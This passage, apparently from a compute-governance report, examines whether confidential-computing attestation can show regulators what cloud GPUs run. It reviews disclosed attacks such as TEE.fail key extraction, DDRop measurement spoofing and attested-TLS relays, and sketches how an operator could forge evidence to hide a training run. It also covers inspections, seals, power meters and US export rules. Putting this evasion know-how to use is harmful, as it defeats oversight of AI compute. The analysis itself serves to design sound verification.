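Flaws in the processor's firmware could help make an attested claim false. In August 2026, Intel disclosed high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the firmware that manages CVMs on its processors (Intel, 2026). At least one was an authentication weakness that software with full privileges inside a CVM could exploit. Intel released a firmware update. The operator is in a good position here because it is both the potential victim and the one who installs the update.

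A customer could also answer the operator's challenge with evidence from another machine. For example, the customer could train a model on one server, run the approved inference image on a second, and present the second server's evidence as the first's.

Researchers found a related weakness in attested TLS, which adds attestation to an ordinary encrypted connection so that a client can tell what software is at the other end. A client could check a genuine CVM and still end up connected to an attacker's machine. The vendor Cocos AI acknowledges in its post *TLS and TEEs* that the problem affected its own product, Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

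The attacker first has to obtain the connection's temporary private key, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*. This is hard for an outsider but may be easy for a customer with full control of its own CVM, so an approved image would have to keep the key out of the customer's reach.

Sardar (2026), who led the research, attributes the problem to tying evidence to a server before anyone has confirmed the server's identity. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, lists 14 published entries for flaws in this kind of attestation, three of them critical. Some entries seem to record the same flaw under different numbers. The draft suggests that attesting after the connection is set up may prevent relays. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix,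 which attests where the server's part of the connection key came from and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

Because an operator knows which processors and GPUs it assigned to the customer, it can also defend itself more simply by rejecting evidence from any others. Intel (2025) notes that platform owners can show which Intel platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

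The operator should check signing keys against its inventory even if it trusts the physical security of its building. A customer could buy a server, extract its signing key, and use that key to forge evidence about a rented machine. The forged evidence would pass a check that only confirms that the certificates lead back to Intel. It should fail the inventory check, because the key belongs to a processor the operator has never owned.

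### An operator deceiving a regulator

An operator might want to hide its own training run, or help a large customer hide one. The operator can attach devices to the servers, install any host software and take as long as it needs. It also controls the rental records and power meters, which an honest operator would use to check a customer's claim.

Two physical attacks are especially relevant. Both require access to the server and control of its host software. TEE.fail (Chuang et al., disclosed October 2025) extracted an Intel signing key from a fully updated machine, using equipment that cost under $1,000. An attacker with that key could sign false evidence about any machine. DDRop (De Meulemeester et al., September 2026) gave an attacker's CVM the launch measurement of a different, trusted CVM, and the attacker's CVM then passed attestation. This worked even in the stronger of TDX's two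 memory protection modes.

DDRop is close to what a dishonest operator would need. The operator could start a CVM that trains a model, replace its measurement with the hash of an approved inference image, and give the regulator a quote with a valid signature. Installing the device takes only one short visit, and its parts cost $159.

TEE.fail also affected GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running work with no protection. They could do this without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU because the GPU's report did not prove which CVM was using the GPU, and they had already forged the evidence about the CVM.

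A dishonest operator might not need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor forge valid attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another, which extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but anyone who has a chip's seed can presumably sign attestation reports as if the chip had the latest firmware.

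The operator could also exploit the three flaws in PCIe link encryption (IDE) described in CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). These would not help an operator replay an old GPU report, because the nonce would show that it was old. But ordinary readings, such as power draw, have no nonce or signature of their own, so a reporting program might add up stale ones. The flaws matter mainly for machines with direct access, because servers that use bounce buffers do not depend on IDE for this traffic.

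| Weakness | Access needed | Was GPU attestation affected? | Reply or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the host | Yes, through a report from another computer | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop | One brief physical visit, plus control of the host | Not directly, but a forged CVM could misreport the GPU's work | Disclosed to Intel and AMD in advance; both already excluded physical attacks |
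| Relays in attested TLS | The connection's temporary private key | Not directly, but a GPU report sent this way could come from another machine | New protocols proposed |
| Flaws in IDE | Physical or low-level access to the PCIe link | CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected | Corrected specification and firmware updates |

The manufacturers have not taken all of these problems equally seriously. Intel (2025), whose employees found the IDE flaws, rated their severity 3.0 out of 10 and published guidance for its Xeon 6 processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail on current processors because an update cannot change how they encrypt memory. AMD has patched against at least one physical attack that it considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, but that flaw was in firmware.

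An honest customer checks attestation for its own protection and might complain if its server failed the check, which gives the regulator another safeguard. A customer colluding with the operator would ignore the failure, and could also supply false training records or help disguise the job.

### Depending on the manufacturer

An attested claim can rest on weak evidence even when nobody has attacked the system. Every design that uses attestation relies on chip makers to write sound firmware, keep their keys safe, publish correct reference values and withdraw trust from compromised chips.

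Attestation depends on firmware, most of which is closed. CENSUS, a security company, tested CVMs with H100s on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Attestation worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify the firmware. Gu and colleagues traced the H100's start-up and could not establish for certain which of two processors inside the GPU produces its attestation report. An NVIDIA talk named one, and NVIDIA's patents named the other.

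A matching hash therefore cannot rule out a flaw or a hidden function in the firmware that NVIDIA released. This would matter more if the firmware also metered or classified workloads, because the regulator would have to trust NVIDIA to count correctly.

The manufacturers could also certify false evidence themselves. CENSUS notes that Intel could sign attestation keys of its own choosing, and the certificate chain would still be valid. Anyone who stole Intel's keys could do the same, as could a government that forced Intel to cooperate. A cloud operator in the United States might reasonably ignore this risk, but a country that relied on claims about a rival's data centres might not, especially if the rival's government had power over the chip maker.

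Attestation also depends on reference values. A machine with bad firmware could pass if NVIDIA published a wrong value, and an honest customer could not prove anything if NVIDIA failed to publish one. Many relying parties also leave the checking to a manufacturer's service or software, which can have faults. Intel (2026) disclosed in August that its library for checking quotes could return too little detail for a customer to judge whether a platform was secure.

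Revocation can limit the damage from a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, and an operator that extracted a key in private would have no reason to tell Intel. The machine in the TEE.fail test had Intel's best status, "UpToDate", when the researchers extracted its key.

Revoking a key also does not show which of its earlier signatures were false. If a regulator collects weekly claims from a server for a year and then learns that somebody stole the server's key on an unknown date, it would have to treat all 52 claims as doubtful. Fresh nonces prevent the operator from backdating new claims, but they cannot show which of the existing claims were forged.

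### Would inspections and seals help?

Some proposed defences would help a customer but not a regulator. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a server is in a secure cloud, or accepting evidence only from particular processors in secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, which would also counter relays. These defences all work by showing that a trusted operator has the server, which doesn't help a regulator that suspects the operator.

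A regulator could instead send inspectors, who would be good at finding devices that have to stay in place. An operator using DDRop would presumably need a device in every server whose measurement it falsified. The owner in the earlier example has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, and the 90-day run of 10^26 operations needed about 32,000 of those GPUs. To hide that run, the owner would have to put devices in about 4,000 servers. An inspector who opened ten of the 12,500 servers at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one device.

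The cost of the devices would not deter the operator. Parts for 4,000 of them would cost about $640,000, while 32,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost $960 million. The operator's main risk is an inspection during the run.

Inspectors are much less likely to catch TEE.fail, because once the operator has extracted a key, it can remove the equipment and put the server back as it was. Tamper evidence could help, such as numbered seals that break when someone opens the server's case. The inspector would have to apply the seals before the operator could extract a key, which probably means at the factory or on delivery. Technicians also have to open servers to replace failed parts, so the regulator would need a way to supervise repairs.

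Manufacturers have begun to add tamper protection to some chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes protection for the back of the silicon, apparently in AMD's Versal Gen 2 chips, which are programmable chips, not the server processors that run CVMs. Protection inside a processor would also do little against a device on the memory bus, which is outside the processor.

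| Weakness | Would inspection help? | Would tamper evidence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Device on the memory bus | Yes, while it is in place | Yes |
| Key stolen by physical access | Rarely | Yes, if the seals came first |
| Software-only attack on the processor | No | No |
| Evidence from another machine | Yes, by recording which chips are where | Yes, by showing that nobody has swapped them |
| Closed firmware or misuse of the manufacturer's keys | No | No |

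### A second, independent signal

A regulator's own power meter or network monitor can expose a false claim even if the operator stole a key, exploited a software flaw or had the manufacturer's help, because these instruments don't rely on the hardware or keys used for attestation. But they can only catch a false claim if the hidden activity changes power use or network traffic.

For example, if an operator ran 64 H100s at full load for a week but claimed they were idle, power readings from the meter would easily show that the claim was false, because fully loaded H100s draw about ten times as much power as idle ones.

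A false claim about the type of job is much harder to catch. Suppose the customer in the earlier chatbot example claims to have used under 5 × 10^21 operations for inference, but instead trained a model on the same 64 GPUs. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, training would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, three times the claimed limit. Yet a busy inference service can draw about as much power as training, so the week's energy use might match the claim. The regulator would need more frequent power readings or traffic records to distinguish the two, and even these may not be enough for a job of this size.

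The signal could also come from the GPU. TEE.fail and DDRop both attack the main processor's memory, while an H100 keeps its memory inside the chip package. If each GPU signed its own count of operations, an operator that had broken only the processor's protections could not change the count. The operator could still send a count from another GPU, but a regulator with a full list of the operator's GPUs would expect a count from each and would notice if two servers sent the same one. The regulator would still depend on NVIDIA's firmware and keys, so a meter on the power cable would still be a useful check that does not involve the chip maker.

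## Which reporting duties could each kind of evidence meet?

An operator can meet most of the duties now in force in the United States from its business records, even if every workload is encrypted, because those duties depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents. Duties that depend on what the customer does with the GPUs are harder to meet. The US government has dropped most of these, but one remains as an exemption in a rule from November 2026.

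### The chip rule of November 2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing power over the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

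That gap largely closed on 19 November 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days to get one.

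Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold.

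An operator can work this out from the rental record without knowing the numerical precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same. The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need about ten years to do 10^26 operations.

The computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, is added together. It is less clear whether rentals by several unrelated Chinese companies are too, because the bureau's text refers to power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A cautious operator would include all the rentals in one total.

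The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them. The rule's summary doesn't mention encrypted workloads or a duty to monitor what customers run. However, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, and an operator can't apply that exemption without some idea of what the customer is running.

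Two other measures from 2026 concern identity more than workloads. Guidance from May confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law (2026). A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. It also requires applicants to list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

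### The duties that lapsed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to requiring knowledge of the workload. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit.

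The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a reporting duty for cloud providers, which it did in January 2024. The proposal would have required US providers to identify their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses and sources of payment. They would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Because this duty depended on what the provider knew, a provider that could not tell what a customer's encrypted workload was doing might have had nothing to report.

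President Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the 10^26 reporting duty and removed the basis for the second part of the proposal. The department does not seem to have issued a final version of either part. It could probably still revive the customer identification part, because it rests on a January 2021 order that the rescission did not affect.

Order 14110 mentioned secure enclaves, a form of confidential computing, only in a list of privacy-protecting technologies. Its reporting duties did not address cases where an operator could not see the workload.

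The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models, and a cloud provider risked liability for helping a customer export one illegally. In some cases the provider was therefore also supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

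Thresholds for training runs still exist elsewhere, but they mainly impose duties on developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission.

### Matching duties to evidence

The table includes one proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that AI companies log all the computing they use, sort it by type of work and publish the totals.

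| What someone needs to know | Source and status | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents the GPUs, and who owns that company | November 2026 rule, in force | Business records |
| Who uses the GPUs through a reseller | November 2026 rule, in force | The reseller's business records |
| Where the chips are | November 2026 rule, in force | Business records |
| How much computing power the customer can use | November 2026 rule, in force | Business records |
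| Whether the job is a commercial recommender system | Exemption in the November 2026 rule | A workload claim |
| Whether a cluster can do 10^20 operations per second | Order 14110, rescinded | Business records |
| Whether a training run exceeds 10^26 operations | Order 14110, rescinded | Business records to rule it out, a workload claim to confirm it |
| Whether a model could help with cyberattacks | 2024 proposal, apparently never final | None of these, unless the customer runs an attested test |
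| Whether the customer will export the model | AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | None of these |
| How much computing goes to each type of work | Dean and Larsen's proposal | Workload claims, checked against business records |

Metadata do not fully meet any of these duties. They are more useful for checking other evidence, such as a claim that GPUs were idle.

An operator can easily establish where its GPUs are because they are in its building, but this is harder for a regulator that does not trust the operator's inventory. An attestation report identifies a GPU but does not show its location. The regulator could estimate how far away the GPU is by sending it a nonce and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Relaying the message would only make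 the GPU seem further away, but a stolen signing key would defeat the test. The estimate would also be much less precise if the GPU took a long time to sign its report.

### Resellers and split rentals

Suppose a company in Singapore rents 100 servers with eight H100s each and sublets them to a Chinese AI developer. The rental is above the threshold, and the rule covers indirect access. But the operator's records show only a customer in Singapore, which may have no Chinese owner.

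Metadata would help little in identifying who controls a training run, since the run draws the same power whoever controls it. The operator might notice connections to addresses in China, but the developer could hide these with a tunnel through another country. The connections could also be innocent, because a Singapore company may have users in China.

Attestation can't fill this gap, because it identifies machines and software, not people or company owners. An approved image could admit only users on an agreed list, but it couldn't stop someone on the list from sharing an account. The operator's best option is probably a contract that requires the reseller to identify its customers and keep records that an auditor can check.

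A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of two operators whose data centres are not linked. Each rental would be about 11 million TPP, just below the threshold, and neither operator would know about the other's rental. Only someone with both operators' records could see that the total exceeds the threshold.

### The recommender exemption

The exemption for recommender systems is the hardest part of the current rule for an operator with encrypted servers. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s, far above the threshold, and says it will use them to suggest products to shoppers. The operator can confirm that the customer is a retailer, but that is weak evidence of how it will use the chips. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and develops Qwen, a leading family of language models.

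Power and traffic might help distinguish recommender systems from language models. Recommender systems often store enormous tables about users and products and spend much of their time looking up entries in them, whereas training a language model is mostly arithmetic. But the classifiers described earlier separate training from inference and other work, and nobody seems to have tested whether they can recognise a recommender system on encrypted GPUs. Some newer recommender systems are also built much like language models, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

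If an approved software image can train only a particular recommender system, a workload claim from that image would be better evidence, at least for a retailer that rarely changes the system's design. It is unclear whether the bureau would accept such a claim, or whether a signed declaration from the customer would be enough.

### Training thresholds and limits

If the 10^26 reporting duty returned, an operator could use rental records to rule out most customers. For the few with enough GPUs, the operator would need a workload claim to confirm that they ran one large training job and to count the operations.

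Some proposals would limit training, not just require reports of it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, writes that checking whether training stays below a limit is arguably harder than checking that GPUs only do inference. One reason is that approved inference software can leave out training code. Enforcing a limit on training requires an accurate count, and somebody has to add up the parts of any run that moves between accounts or operators.

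Dean and Larsen's proposal would need a reliable breakdown of everything an AI company does. In their example, restrictions reduce the share of a company's computing spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. A cloud operator could check the total GPU-hours against its rental records, but not how the company divided them. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

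An error of that size could still matter. If it let a company with 100,000 H100s misreport 6% of its computing, the company could hide about 7.5 × 10^25 operations a year at 40% utilisation.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that these tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites.

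### What a model is for

Business records and power readings can't show what a model is for, and a workload claim can show only part of it. A model's possible uses depend on what it learned, and the same model might help people repair software or break into it. The 2024 proposal concerned models that could help with cyberattacks, and somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it could.

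A customer could run an agreed test inside the CVM and send the operator an attested score without revealing the weights. The score would show how the model did on that test, but the customer could still retrain the model afterwards or use it for something the test did not cover.

### Should operators be the ones to report?

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud operators are well placed to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Developers need huge amounts of computing to train the most powerful models, and a fairly small number of companies supply much of it. Operators already bill these developers and can cut off a customer that breaks the law. Heim and colleagues propose that operators secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report, and in some cases enforce rules.

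Under confidential computing, an operator can still keep records of rentals and disconnect a customer, but it loses much of its ability to verify what the customer reports. The case for using operators as record keepers is therefore much stronger than the case for using them as inspectors, at least until they can get reliable workload claims.

Customers may object that even rental records reveal business secrets. A sudden increase in a developer's GPU count could show that it is about to train a new model, and several large cloud companies develop competing models themselves. Heim and colleagues propose restricting oversight to very large users and relying on information that operators mostly already hold. This answers the objection to record keeping fairly well, since the operator learns little new. But the government would receive new information, so the law would have to limit who can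 see the reports and what they may use them for.

Checking customers seems affordable if the duty covers only large rentals. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so a $50,000 ownership check would add less than 0.4%. The same check would cost far more than the rental itself for a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon. It would also cost much more if the operator had to trace every customer of every reseller.

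Losing customers may cost far more. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule. But most of that cost comes from restricting Chinese customers and would arise no matter who did the checking.

Strict duties could also drive customers to operators in other countries. The November rule partly prevents this by applying to the chips wherever they are, even after resale or inclusion in a foreign product. It can't prevent a developer from building its own data centre, where no separate operator would report on it. Google and Meta already train models in their own data centres, so governments would need outside auditors or independent meters for some of the largest training runs.

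Liability is harder to resolve because US export rules define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. An operator that chose not to ask who owned a customer could therefore be liable. Merely selling encrypted servers seems unlikely to count as deliberate avoidance, since customers have good security reasons to want them, but the November rule is so new that no one has tested this.

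The same definition could discourage operators from looking for evidence. An operator that runs a classifier on its power readings might be treated as knowing what the classifier suggested, even though most of the flags could be wrong when training is rare. An operator that kept only billing records would have less to explain. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by specifying which records operators must keep and protecting them from liability if they keep those records honestly and follow up on clear warning signs. They could also make customers liable for false workload claims, so that operators would not have to guarantee what they cannot see.
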